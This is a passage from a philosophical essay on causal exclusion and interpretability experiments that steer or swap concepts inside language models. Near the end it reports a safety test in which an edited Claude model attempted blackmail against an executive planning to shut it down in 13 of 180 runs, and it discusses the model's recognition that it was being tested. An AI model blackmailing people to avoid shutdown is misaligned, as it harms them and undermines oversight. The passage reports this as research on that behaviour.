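4. I is statistically independent of every other cause of Y that acts by a route not running through X. If the experimenter happens to pick people who have just had a drink, the instruction doesn't give them water, but the result is misleading in the same way.

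X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probabilities while all the other variables in the set are held fixed. Any intermediate steps between X and Y that are not in the set may change.

Single units pass this test. Suppose a researcher overwrites *a* with 0 in the state a = 2, b = 1, d = 1. The overwriting sets *a* regardless of the input and affects *y* only through *a*. If the researcher tosses a coin to decide when to do it, the overwriting is also independent of *b* and *d*. The output drops from 1 to 0, so *a* is a cause of *y*.

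Interventionists explain causes in terms of interventions, but their definition of an intervention uses the word "causes". Woodward denies that this circle is vicious, though Baumgartner notes that not everyone agrees. Weslake points out that the circle does no harm in this debate, because the question is whether high-level states are causes, not whether we can define causation in noncausal terms.

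### Baumgartner's argument

Several philosophers hoped that interventionism would protect high-level causes from Kim. Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, argued that Woodward's definition does the opposite. He wrote about mental and physical states, but the argument applies directly to the toy network:

1. C causes *y* only if an intervention on C with respect to *y* is possible.
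2. By condition 4, that intervention must be statistically independent of every cause of *y* that acts by a route not running through C.
3. The pattern of *a* and *b* causes *y*.
4. The pattern does not cause C, and C does not cause the pattern, because supervenience is not a causal relation. The pattern's route to *y* therefore does not run through C.
5. C cannot change unless the pattern changes.
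6. Anything that changes C is therefore correlated with the pattern, so it is not an intervention on C.
7. C does not cause *y*.

The requirement to keep the other variables fixed leads to the same conclusion. To test C on its own, a researcher would have to remove C while keeping the pattern at (2, 1). This is impossible because C is absent only when the two activations sum to less than 2, and here they sum to 3.

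This argument rests on weaker assumptions than Kim's. It assumes only that the activations are among the causes of the output, not that they are sufficient for it, so the rounding errors and random draws that complicate completeness do not weaken it. It also does not assume that overdetermination is rare. Baumgartner points out that interventionism can count two neurons as causes even if they overdetermine an effect every time, because a researcher can keep one silent and switch the other on and off. C, by contrast, fails to qualify as a cause because nobody can switch it separately from its realizer.

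Leaving *a* and *b* out of the description doesn't help, because condition 4 covers every cause of *y*, including those the researcher has not listed.

Baumgartner does not believe the conclusion. He agrees with his opponents that scientists should find out which high-level states have low-level effects, and that no philosophical argument can settle this in advance. He infers that one of the premises is wrong, either the assumption that C is distinct from its realizer, which the identity reply denies, or Woodward's account of causation and interventions.

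### What to control for

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober had already rejected this kind of reasoning in 2007, and Baumgartner's papers are partly a response to them. Shapiro and Sober say that to test whether X causes Y, we must control for the common causes of X and Y, but not for the state that realizes X. If we hold the realizer fixed, we are asking whether X has an effect in addition to its realizer's. They think this is the wrong question, since X can cause Y without adding to the realizer's effect.

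Hoffmann-Kolss illustrates the point with rainfall. Suppose botanists want to know whether a plant grows better when a region gets more than 70 millimeters of rain a month in summer. It would be pointless to require them to vary whether rainfall exceeds 70 millimeters while holding the exact amount at, say, 80, because that is impossible. That impossibility doesn't show that heavy rain has no effect on plants.

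Baumgartner replies that Shapiro and Sober claim to be using Woodward's theory while dropping conditions that the theory contains. The best reconstruction he can find limits the theory to cases where interventions are possible. Woodward took a similar line in 2008, when he wrote that a causal claim is ill-defined if the interventions it involves are logically or conceptually impossible. This blocks the argument, because the impossibility of intervening on C no longer shows that C does nothing. But, as Baumgartner points out, it gives very little to someone who believes that C caused the output. That person thinks the claim is true, not that it is meaningless or outside the theory.

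Woodward later changed the definition of an intervention. *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward 2011) argues that exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what we should control for. In the 2015 version quoted by Hoffmann-Kolss, an intervention on X also sets X's realizer to a matching value, and the conditions on interventions do not apply to variables tied to X only by supervenience or definition. A researcher who makes C absent may therefore change *a* and *b*, but the intervention must still be independent of *d*.

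This exemption is hard to state precisely. Hoffmann-Kolss calls a set of variables a supervenience base of X if their values determine the value of X. Any variable supervenes on a set that contains it, whatever else the set contains, so exempting every member of a base would exempt every confounder. Exempting only variables that some base cannot do without also fails. Let S equal 1 if the person takes both the drug and the water or takes neither, and 0 otherwise. S and whether she drank the water together determine whether she took the drug, but neither does alone. The water is therefore an indispensable part of a base for taking the drug, so the rule exempts it and the useless drug counts as a cause of relief.

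Nobody would count S as part of taking a drug. Allowing only the network's own units in a base might rule out such tricks, but researchers often describe a layer by directions instead. If we describe the toy network by the three quantities *a* + *d*, *b* and *d*, we can recover *a* by subtraction, so the three together determine whether C is present, and no two of them do. The rule would then exempt *d*, which has nothing to do with C. We know this only because C is defined in terms of *a* and *b*, and a real model's concept of harm has no such definition.

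Hoffmann-Kolss considers two repairs. One exempts only variables that *ground* X, meaning that X holds because they do. The other admits only reasonably natural variables, which would exclude S. Each relies on a philosophical notion that the definition of an intervention was supposed to avoid.

### Separate models for the concept and its realizer

Weslake blocks the argument without a list of exemptions. In his framework, a causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others, and its variables must be *independently manipulable*, meaning that it is possible to set them to every combination of their values. C has two values and the pattern has nine, but half of the eighteen combinations are impossible, such as C absent with (2, 1), so no model can contain both C and the pattern.

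Weslake then amends conditions 3 and 4 so that they apply only within models that contain I, X and Y. The pattern never appears in a model with C, so it cannot count as an alternative route to the output. C can share a model with *d*, because all four combinations of their values are possible. In that model, *y* equals 1 if C is present and *d* = 1, and 0 otherwise, so changing C while *d* = 1 changes *y*. Because Weslake requires only one accurate model, C is a cause of *y*. The pattern is also a cause of *y*, in a model that omits C, so the exclusion principle is false.

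The amendment does not make everything that correlates with the activations a cause. Suppose engineers add a monitoring unit *m* that takes the value 1 when a + b is at least 2 and has no outgoing connections. In normal operation, *m* always has the same value as C. A researcher can overwrite *m* with 0 while leaving *a* at 2 and *b* at 1, so *m* can be included in the same causal model as *a* and *b*. The output stays at 1 after this change, so *m* is not a cause of the output.

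Weslake makes the corresponding point about minds. A dualist thinks a mental state could in principle change while the brain stayed the same, so the dualist's mental states resemble *m*. If the brain is sufficient for behavior, changing only the mental states would not affect behavior. A physicalist's mental states resemble C. The amended definition therefore blocks the exclusion argument against physicalists but not against dualists, as Bennett thought a good solution should.

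### Does the amendment dodge the question?

An exclusionist wants to know whether C contributes anything once the pattern is in place, and can object that Weslake wins only by forbidding any model from representing that question.

Weslake's main answer is that the comparison cannot be made. Conditions 3 and 4 are meant to remove confounders, and he argues that something can be a confounder only if we can manipulate it independently of the supposed cause. Water is a confounder for the drug because people can take one without the other.

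Sober made a similar argument in terms of probabilities. On the kind of theory he considered, C is a positive cause of an effect E if

P(E | C and X) ≥ P(E | not C and X)

for every background condition X, with a strict inequality for at least one. If X is the pattern (2, 1), the right-hand side is the probability that y = 1 given that C is absent and the pattern is (2, 1). A conditional probability is a ratio, and here the ratio is 0 divided by 0. The comparison has no value, so it can't show that C makes no difference. With the monitoring unit, a researcher can make the comparison and finds no difference.

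Weslake offers three more considerations:

- Scientists do not control for realizers. The botanists in Hoffmann-Kolss's example would accept that heavy rain helps plants grow without holding the exact rainfall fixed.
- The strict rule proves too much. For any variable we can define another that is tied to it by logic. Let a′ = 2a. Then a′ also affects *y*, and nobody can change *a* while holding a′ fixed. If we had to, *a* would cause nothing, and the same would be true of every variable.
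- If every level of reality had a lower level beneath it, the strict rule would let each level take away the causal role of the one above, and nothing would cause anything. The amended definition does not have this result. Even without an infinite series of levels, the strict rule threatens the activations, since many different electrical states of a chip can store the number 2.

The argument from a′ is the most damaging to Woodward's original wording, but an exclusionist can partly answer it. Doubling *a* only changes the unit of measurement, so *a* and a′ are arguably one property under two names. A rule that exempts renamings would let *a* count as a cause and still exclude C, which groups several patterns together. But the same rule would imply that getting more than 70 millimeters of rain never caused a plant to grow better, and that only the exact amount of rain did. An exclusionist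 can accept this, though it would make most causal claims in biology and medicine false.

Experiments can't settle the matter, because every action that switches C also switches the pattern, so both sides predict the same output in every case. They disagree about whether a cause has to make a difference when we control for all other causes, or only for all other *independent* causes. Weslake does not claim that his arguments are decisive, but they give good reason to think that the second requirement is closer to what experimenters mean by a cause. Accepting it does not imply that C has any influence beyond that of its realizers.

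The amendment also has a price, which Hoffmann-Kolss illustrates with a pendulum. Its period depends on its length L and on the acceleration of gravity g:

T = 2π√(L/g)

The pendulum formula gives only one period for each length, so a pendulum one meter long takes about two seconds to swing back and forth. If the formula made other combinations of length and period impossible in the relevant sense, the two could not appear in the same model, and length would not count as a cause of period. Weslake therefore needs to distinguish what the laws of nature rule out from what is impossible in a stronger, metaphysical sense. Hoffmann-Kolss thinks this distinction is defensible but controversial.

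The distinction is easier to draw in a network. The unit *t* depends on *a* and *b* just as reliably as C does, but a researcher can overwrite *t* with 0 while the pattern stays at (2, 1), and cannot make C absent in that state. The pattern's link to *t* can be broken because it runs through weights and a computation, whereas its link to C follows from what "at least 2" means. The test is less clear for a concept whose link to the activations is unknown. Weslake's defense also takes a different form when the sufficient activations do not guarantee the high-level state, which may be true of goals and beliefs.

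### Causal graphs and the missing arrow

The same disagreement arises over causal Bayesian networks. These are not artificial neural networks but diagrams in which arrows represent direct causes, combined with probabilities for the values of the variables. Stern and Eva (2020), in *Antireductionist Interventionism*, explain the two conditions that connect arrows to probabilities:

- Causal Markov condition: once we know a variable's direct causes, no variable that is not one of its effects tells us anything more about it.
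- Causal minimality condition: the graph has no arrow that we could delete without violating the Markov condition.

They give the example of daily sales of ice cream and suntan lotion, which rise and fall together. A graph of only these two variables needs an arrow between them to satisfy the Markov condition, but the arrow is misleading because hot weather explains both. The method therefore also requires *causal sufficiency*, which means the graph must include every common cause of its variables.

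A concept and its realizer are also correlated, though neither causes the other. To handle such cases, Stern and Eva let an arrow represent either causation or supervenience, as the philosopher Alexander Gebharter had done in 2017 in a defense of the exclusion argument. In a graph of the toy network, the pattern has one arrow to C and another to *y*, and *d* has an arrow to *y*. Adding an arrow from C to *y* would violate minimality, because given the pattern (2, 1) and d = 1, the probability that y = 1 is already 1, and learning that C is present doesn't change it. Like Baumgartner's argument, this one doesn't require the activations to be sufficient for the output.

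In the toy network, though, the same conditions permit a graph in which the pattern has an arrow to C, C has an arrow to *y*, and no arrow runs directly from the pattern to *y*. Once we know whether C is present and whether *d* is on, knowing the pattern does not help us predict *y*. We cannot delete any of the remaining arrows, so this graph is minimal too. The probabilities therefore give us no reason to prefer the pattern over C as the direct cause.

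This tie occurs only because C fits the output perfectly. For u = a + 3b, or for *y* without the second ReLU term, the pattern still adds information when we know C, so the graph must keep the direct arrow from the pattern. Real concepts rarely fit perfectly, so the conditions will nearly always favor a graph with a direct arrow from the activations.

Stern and Eva argue that Gebharter relies on contentious hidden premises, including one about which variables belong in the graph. A graph containing only C, *d* and *y* needs an arrow from C to *y*, and that arrow is legitimate unless the pattern is a common cause that we have wrongly left out, as we did with the weather. The two cases differ because a shop can raise its ice cream sales by cutting prices without raising sales of suntan lotion, whereas no one can change C without changing the pattern. No experiment could therefore reveal that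 the correlation between C and *y* was spurious in the way that the correlation between the two products was.

A graph that contains both levels has no arrow from C to *y*. Gebharter's other premise is that C is therefore not a cause at all, but this does not follow by Weslake's one-model standard.

Gebharter (2024) explores a probabilistic form of supervenience, on which the low-level state determines only the probability of the high-level state. This does not apply to C, because each activation pattern determines with certainty whether C is present. It could matter for a concept not defined by the current activations.

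### More than one way to remove a concept

If an intervention on C may change *a* and *b*, somebody has to decide how to change them. Starting from (2, 1) with *d* on, a researcher can make C absent in three ways:

| New pattern | y | u = a + 3b |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3 |

If C were absent, *y* would be 0, but *u* could take any of three values, so "make C absent" is an ambiguous intervention with respect to *u*. Lowering total cholesterol is ambiguous in the same way. LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and HDL cholesterol does not, so the benefit depends on which kind a treatment lowers.

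Even the direction of the effect can be unclear. If we weight all nine patterns equally, *u* averages about 5.3 when C is present and 1.3 when it is absent, which suggests that removing C lowers *u*. But switching from (2, 0) to (0, 1) removes C and raises *u* from 2 to 3.

If we choose the pattern closest to the original, the choice depends on how we measure distance and how we scale the activations. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are two one-unit steps from (2, 1), but (1, 0) is closer in a straight line, at a distance of about 1.4 compared with 2. If we rescale *b* by 3, as we rescaled *a* earlier, the starting pattern becomes (2, 3) and (0, 1) becomes (0, 3). The straight-line distances are then about 3.2 to (1, 0) and 2 to (0, 3), so the nearest way of removing C gives u = 3 instead of u = 1, although the network computes the same function as before.

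Ambiguity also creates a problem for the relaxed definition of an intervention. The condition "*a* is greater than *b*" holds at (2, 1) and has no special connection with the output. Switching to (0, 0) makes it false and changes *y* to 0. If one such change is enough to show causation, the condition counts as a cause of *y*, and so does almost any other way of grouping the nine patterns. Hoffmann-Kolss reports a similar finding by Thomas Blanchard that standard ways of avoiding Baumgartner's argument sometimes credit a whole object with effects that only one of its parts has.

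A condition of Woodward's, which Weslake calls realization independence, would exclude these cases. It requires an intervention to have the same effect however it is carried out. The statement "*a* is greater than *b*" fails this condition with respect to *y*, because switching to (1, 1) also makes the statement false but leaves *y* at 1. C meets the condition with respect to *y* but not with respect to *u*.

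Weslake doubts that this can be a strict condition on causes. Most people would agree that the presence of air caused a match to light. But removing the oxygen would have kept the match from lighting, while changing only the other gases would have made no difference, so the condition seems to imply that the air was not a cause. A more lenient use of the condition avoids this result by treating a causal claim that fails it as incomplete, rather than false, until the speaker says which way of removing the cause they mean.

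Variables that lump alternatives together cause trouble for Woodward's definition of an intervention. In *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism?*, Hoffmann-Kolss (2023) proposes to exclude those whose values combine states with very different causal powers. "C is absent" combines three patterns that have the same power over *y* but different powers over *u*, so on this proposal C would be a good variable for explaining *y* but a doubtful one for explaining *u*.

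The effect of changing a concept can also be ambiguous in one direction only. Without the second ReLU term, and with *d* on, all three ways of making C absent still give y = 0, but making C present gives 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether a + b becomes 2, 3 or 4. We can therefore predict that removing C would bring the output to 0, but the claim that adding C would produce a particular output is not well defined. Switching a concept on or off inside a trained language model also requires writing in particular activations, so a report that removing the concept changed the reply is incomplete unless it includes the activations the researcher used as a replacement.

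## What have experiments that alter concepts inside language models shown?

To test whether a concept affects a trained language model's output, researchers change some of the model's activations, run the rest of the forward pass and check whether the output changes as it should if the concept mattered. They cannot switch off the concept while leaving every activation unchanged. The conclusions they can draw depend on how they found the concept and what they replaced it with.

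### Finding a concept and changing it

C was easy to find because it is defined in terms of *a* and *b*. To find a concept in a real model, researchers have to start from something else, such as examples of the concept or its effects on the output.

The simplest method compares average activations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, in which a character feels that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions, which gave a direction for that emotion. These directions also picked up features unrelated to emotion, so the researchers removed from them the main directions in which activations vary across emotionally neutral text.

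In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The substitute replaces the model's neurons, but not its attention heads, with 30 million "features", few of which are active at any time. The researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and they group features with related labels, such as those for Texas. Because the substitute only approximates the model, they use it to form hypotheses, which they test by changing activations in the original.

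*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a third method, the Jacobian lens, which calculates how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the model's tendency to produce a given token, immediately or later. Averaging these effects over a thousand prompts gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. The *J-space component* of a set of activations is the part that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce.

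Once researchers have found a concept's direction, they can steer the model by adding that direction to its activations, or remove the concept by subtracting the activations' component along it. The table shows both edits on the toy network, with (1, 1) as the direction for C and *d* on. The last row is a control in which the activations change by the same amount as in the removal, but along (1, −1), so a + b stays the same.

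| Edit | Pattern before | Pattern after | a + b after | y before | y after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer by adding (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the part along (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Make an equal change along (1, −1) | (2, 1) | (3.5, −0.5) | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A swap exchanges the amounts of two directions in the activations. In a simplified case, activations with 3 units of "spider", none of "ant" and 5 of something unrelated would end up with no "spider", 3 units of "ant" and the same 5 unrelated units. The researchers then check which token is now most probable, or they sample many replies and have a grader score them.

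### Changing an intermediate step

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers turned down the Texas features and turned on the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". A random disturbance might stop a model from saying "Austin", but it would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had put in. The researchers also found a shortcut to "Austin" operating alongside the Texas step.

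The researchers used the Jacobian lens to run the same kind of test many times. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider". When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, it answered "6". They made such swaps on 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, picking each replacement at random from the same category. The expected new answer became the most probable one in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

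The spider direction might partly encode "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly rather than through an intermediate step. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's layers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

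Lindsey and colleagues found a longer chain of causes in rhyming poems. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases, and the injection also changed the words leading up to it. When they tried this kind of edit at each token in one poem, it worked only at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at, and they chose their case studies from prompts where the method had worked. They estimate that it gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

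### The same concept in different settings

If a concept makes the difference to a model's behavior, its effect should stay the same when its realizer changes. Lindsey and colleagues asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. When they instead replaced the size features of "small" with heat features from "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in all three.

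The model mostly does not handle antonyms separately in each language. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active for all three prompts. The realizers in the three languages therefore overlap heavily in the middle of the model, which makes the concept less multiply realized than the different words suggest. Because of this overlap, the experiment doesn't quite show that an effect survives a change of realizer. Near the input and the output, the features are much more specific to each language.

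The Jacobian-lens researchers instead tested the same edit on different questions. When they swapped "France" for "China" inside the model on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, the model gave the correct new answer each time. But across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, similar swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

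The failures are hard to interpret. Swaps failed mostly where the original concept's direction had been weak in the activations. The model may do arithmetic on small numbers without using the J-space, or it may use a concept of "three" whose direction differs from the one for the token "three", in which case the researchers changed the wrong activations. A failed edit is evidence against the claim that the edited activations carry the concept and cause the answer, but the concept may still cause the answer in some other form.

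### Would any change of the same size do?

A large enough change to a model's activations will disrupt its output whatever the change represents, so it helps to compare it with a control change of the same size. In the toy table, the removal along (1, 1) and the control change along (1, −1) move the pattern by the same distance, but only the removal affects C and *y*.

The Jacobian-lens researchers made this kind of comparison within a single concept. For each concept, they averaged activations to get a direction, without using the lens, and split it into its J-space component and the remainder. In one test, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it, then tried to make it name a different item, using changes of equal size. In another, they used 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each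 swap worked.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the five most probable outputs | Two-step question: new answer the most probable |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian-lens directions | 88 | 60 |
| J-space component of the concept's direction | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder of the concept's direction | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with the relevant part of the J-space held at its original values | 0 | 6 |

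In the naming test, the remainder accounted for about 93 percent of the variance in the concept's direction, yet swapping it had little effect. In the two-step questions, swapping it had some effect, but most of that disappeared when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the J-space. In these tests, a part's share of the concept's direction was therefore a poor guide to its causal effect.

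The lens picks directions for their effect on the model's output, so we should expect them to control which sport appears there. The two-step questions are a better test because the swapped word never appears in the output.

Sofroniew and colleagues compared different concepts at the same strength. They had the model choose between activities from a list of 64, in 4,032 ordered pairs, and used its choices to calculate Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" direction more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

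They then steered the model with 35 emotions, one at a time, while it read half of the activities, and used the other half as a control group. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its matches against an opponent would then win about 77 percent after the increase or 15 percent after the decrease. Across all 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely matched the original correlation (r = 0.85). The researchers used the same steering strength every time, so differences in strength cannot explain why some emotions raised the scores and others lowered them. However, the experiment measured only whether the model gave a higher score to the token "A" or "B".

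The Jacobian-lens researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on its ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They then tested the original and trained models, without asking for reflections, on 27 transcripts in which an agent has invented a software bug and has to summarize its progress. On a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real, training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. The edit therefore undid most of the training's effect without making the model more dishonest in general.

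The evidence from a second benchmark is weaker. Training lowered the model's deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 directions from the trained model raised it to 0.23. But removing the same directions from the original model also raised its score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the increase in the trained model may be unrelated to what the training added.

### Concepts that are present but make no difference

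The Jacobian-lens researchers also gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages whose language was never stated. "Spanish" appeared in the lens to a similar extent whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or notice a sentence in another language. The researchers then swapped Spanish for French.

After researchers swapped a representation inside a language model, only some of its outputs changed. The model said that a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence among the Spanish ones.

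This supports the point that a causal claim has to specify its effect. It also suggests that a concept can have more than one realizer within a single forward pass. The model must have had information about the language somewhere to write good Spanish, but it used activations other than the ones the researchers swapped. The claim "It wrote in Spanish because it represented the passage as Spanish" is false if it refers to the swapped representation, but may be true if it refers to another.

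In a related experiment, the researchers used passages with lines of a fixed width. When they asked how many characters one line had, the model answered 46, and an edit that mapped numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. When the model only had to continue the text, it broke its lines in the right places, no numbers appeared in the lens, and the edit did not move the breaks. The pattern held across eleven passages. The number in the J-space that the model reports when asked therefore plays no part in where it breaks the line, even though it would be natural to explain a break by saying that the model had counted 46 characters.

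### How a defender of exclusion can redescribe the results

All of these experiments change activations, so a defender of exclusion can say that changing some numbers turned "8" into "6", and that "spider" and "ant" are only labels for those numbers. As with C in the toy network, no result could contradict this description.

This redescription doesn't change the experiments' main finding, though. The researchers predicted the new answer from what the changed activations represented, and the size of the change was a poor guide to its effect. An exclusionist can accept this and treat the concept as a useful way to keep track of which numbers matter. But if causes are difference-makers, the same finding is evidence that the concept is a cause. So the experiments mainly bear on whether a particular network has concepts that fit its behavior.

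Even for them, the fit is imperfect, because List and Menzies' presence condition allows no exceptions and a swap that works in 70 percent of trials falls well short. The tools may cause some of the failures, but we can't tell from the results how many.

### Activations that never occur naturally

In the toy table, removing C changed (2, 1) to (0.5, −0.5). No input gives *b* a negative value, since both units take only the values 0, 1 and 2. Edits to real models can also produce unnatural states. To make a model give synonyms instead of antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues used six times the features' normal activation, and the edit began to work only at about four times.

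This could be misleading if the edit activates a computation that no real input activates. Suppose we add ReLU(a − 2) to the toy network's output. This term is 0 for all nine natural patterns. Steering (1, 1) by 3 units along (1, −1) gives (4, −2). The sum a + b is still 2, so C is still present, but the extra term is now 2 and the output rises from 1 to 3. A researcher would conclude that a − b affects the output, although it doesn't on any real input.

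One precaution is to use only replacement values that occur naturally. Geiger and colleagues define interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it would have had for a different input. This reduces the risk of creating an unnatural state but doesn't remove it, because the combination of values can still be new. For example, if the only naturally occurring values of (*a*, *b*) are (2, 1) and (0, 0), taking *a* from the second pair and *b* from the first gives (0, 1), which never occurs.

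Another precaution is to check which route an effect takes through the model. The Jacobian-lens researchers held part of the J-space at its original values and showed that most of the effect of the other activations passed through that part. This method can test only the routes that researchers think to block.

### Two variables that are always equal

Experiments can mislead even when they use natural activations. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model in which two variables are equal on every input considered, but only one of them causes the output. The post argues that a high-level description that names the wrong variable as the cause can still count as a causal abstraction of the model.

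A small network shows how that could happen. Suppose *p* copies one input, *q* copies the other, the output is *p*, and the only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1). A researcher defines a high-level variable V as the value of *q* and claims that V causes the output. Overwriting *q* alone would refute this, since the output would not change. But if the researcher may change V by setting *p* and *q* together, the output changes with V, as the claim predicts. The excluded inputs, (0, 1) and (1, 0), would reveal the mistake.

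One commenter on the post replied that the explanation should state that it applies only when the two inputs are equal. The author answered that this would make the explanation's predictions correct without making it a good account of how the model works on those inputs. That seems right, because the output came from *p* even when *q* had the same value, just as only one of two rocks thrown at a bottle breaks it.

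The puzzle does not help the exclusion argument, because a researcher can overwrite *p* or *q* alone, and the definition of an intervention on *q* already rules out setting both. But it is a practical problem. If every harmful request in an experiment is also rude, a direction that researchers label "harmful" might really represent rudeness, and swapping in activations from other requests in the same set would not reveal the difference. *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a study of emotion, tries to prevent a similar confusion by keeping all emotion words out of the input texts.

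### Mappings that can find almost anything

So far, each concept has been a direction or a group of features. Researchers could also use more complicated rules to map activations to concepts, which would make concepts easier to find but make it harder to know whether finding one means anything. Geiger and colleagues warn that loosening the limits on these mappings may allow too many claims about what a system represents.

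Suppose a network takes two inputs, *p* and *q*, which can each be 0 or 1, and outputs ReLU(*p* + *q* − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Someone proposes that the network first computes *S*, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match, and then outputs 1 only if *p* = 1 and *S* = 0. This proposal gives the right output for every input. To test it, we change *S* while keeping *p* the same, which means flipping *q*.

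| p | q | S | Output | Output predicted after switching S | Actual output after flipping q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The proposal passes every test, but the network only adds its two inputs and subtracts 1. It has no separate step that compares them, so the comparison happens only in the mapping from *p* and *q* to S. If we allowed only directions, we would never find S, because no weighted sum of *p* and *q* is high exactly when they differ. But that restriction could also make us miss real concepts, since a network might represent one in a way that no single direction captures.

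Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe a similar problem with methods that learn a set of features without labeled examples. Many different sets can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. For example, one set might have separate features for speech and music, while another has features that mix the two. They also cite work in which automatic interpretability scores were high even for random structure. A convincing label on a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the concept.

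### What would show that a concept was not the cause?

Joshi and colleagues separate three questions that people often answer with the same evidence. They apply them to refusals:

- Association: do certain activations predict that the model will refuse?
- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
- Counterfactual: would this particular reply have been different if those activations had been different?

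Steering that reliably changes a model's behavior gives researchers a "control handle", but it does not show that the model normally uses the concept they meant to alter. The direction they steer along may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model would not otherwise take. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half of 186 claims from 50 papers could be read as going beyond what the methods supported. They attribute this to unsettled terminology and do not think that it makes the findings unreliable.

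The claim that a model refused because it took the request to be harmful is about one occasion, so it is a counterfactual claim. Researchers have an advantage over psychologists in testing such claims, because they can rerun the same prompt with one change. The result still depends on which replacement activations they choose and whether a backup component compensates for the change.

Prompts alone can provide evidence against the claim about harm, without any editing of the model. If the model refuses because of a stock phrase, it should also refuse harmless requests that contain the phrase and comply with harmful ones that do not. Prompts that separate harm from the phrase serve the same purpose as the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the forum puzzle. If the model's refusals follow the phrase, the claim about harm is false, even if a direction for harm predicts refusals well on ordinary prompts.

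The case for a concept that has passed this test would be weaker if unrelated changes of the same size altered the output just as often, or if the effect disappeared when researchers used realizers from other languages or other kinds of text. In the second case, the concept might still be the cause on the prompts where the edit worked, but the general claim would be wrong.

In a safety test of Sonnet 4.5, an AI assistant could blackmail an executive after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 percent of them it wrote that the scenario was a test. After the Jacobian-lens researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model mentioned a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. These results refute the claim that the model behaved well only because it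 recognized the test, but support the weaker claim that this recognition contributed to its good behavior.

If the model had avoided blackmail only because it recognized the test, it should have attempted blackmail in most of the edited runs, but in 167 of them it did not. The results better fit the claim that this recognition sometimes made the difference. However, the model attempted blackmail in only 13 runs, and the claim would be secure only if removing unrelated directions by the same amount left the blackmail rate near zero.

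## Do goals and beliefs face a further problem?

Whether C is present depends only on the activations *a* and *b*. Beliefs and goals may be different, because they have content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, content is what people think, believe or desire, and theories of content try to explain how thoughts can be about things. What a state is about may depend on facts that the current activations don't determine, such as what the network was trained on. If so, two networks could have the same activations, later weights and output, although only one of them has the belief or goal.

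### What makes a state about something

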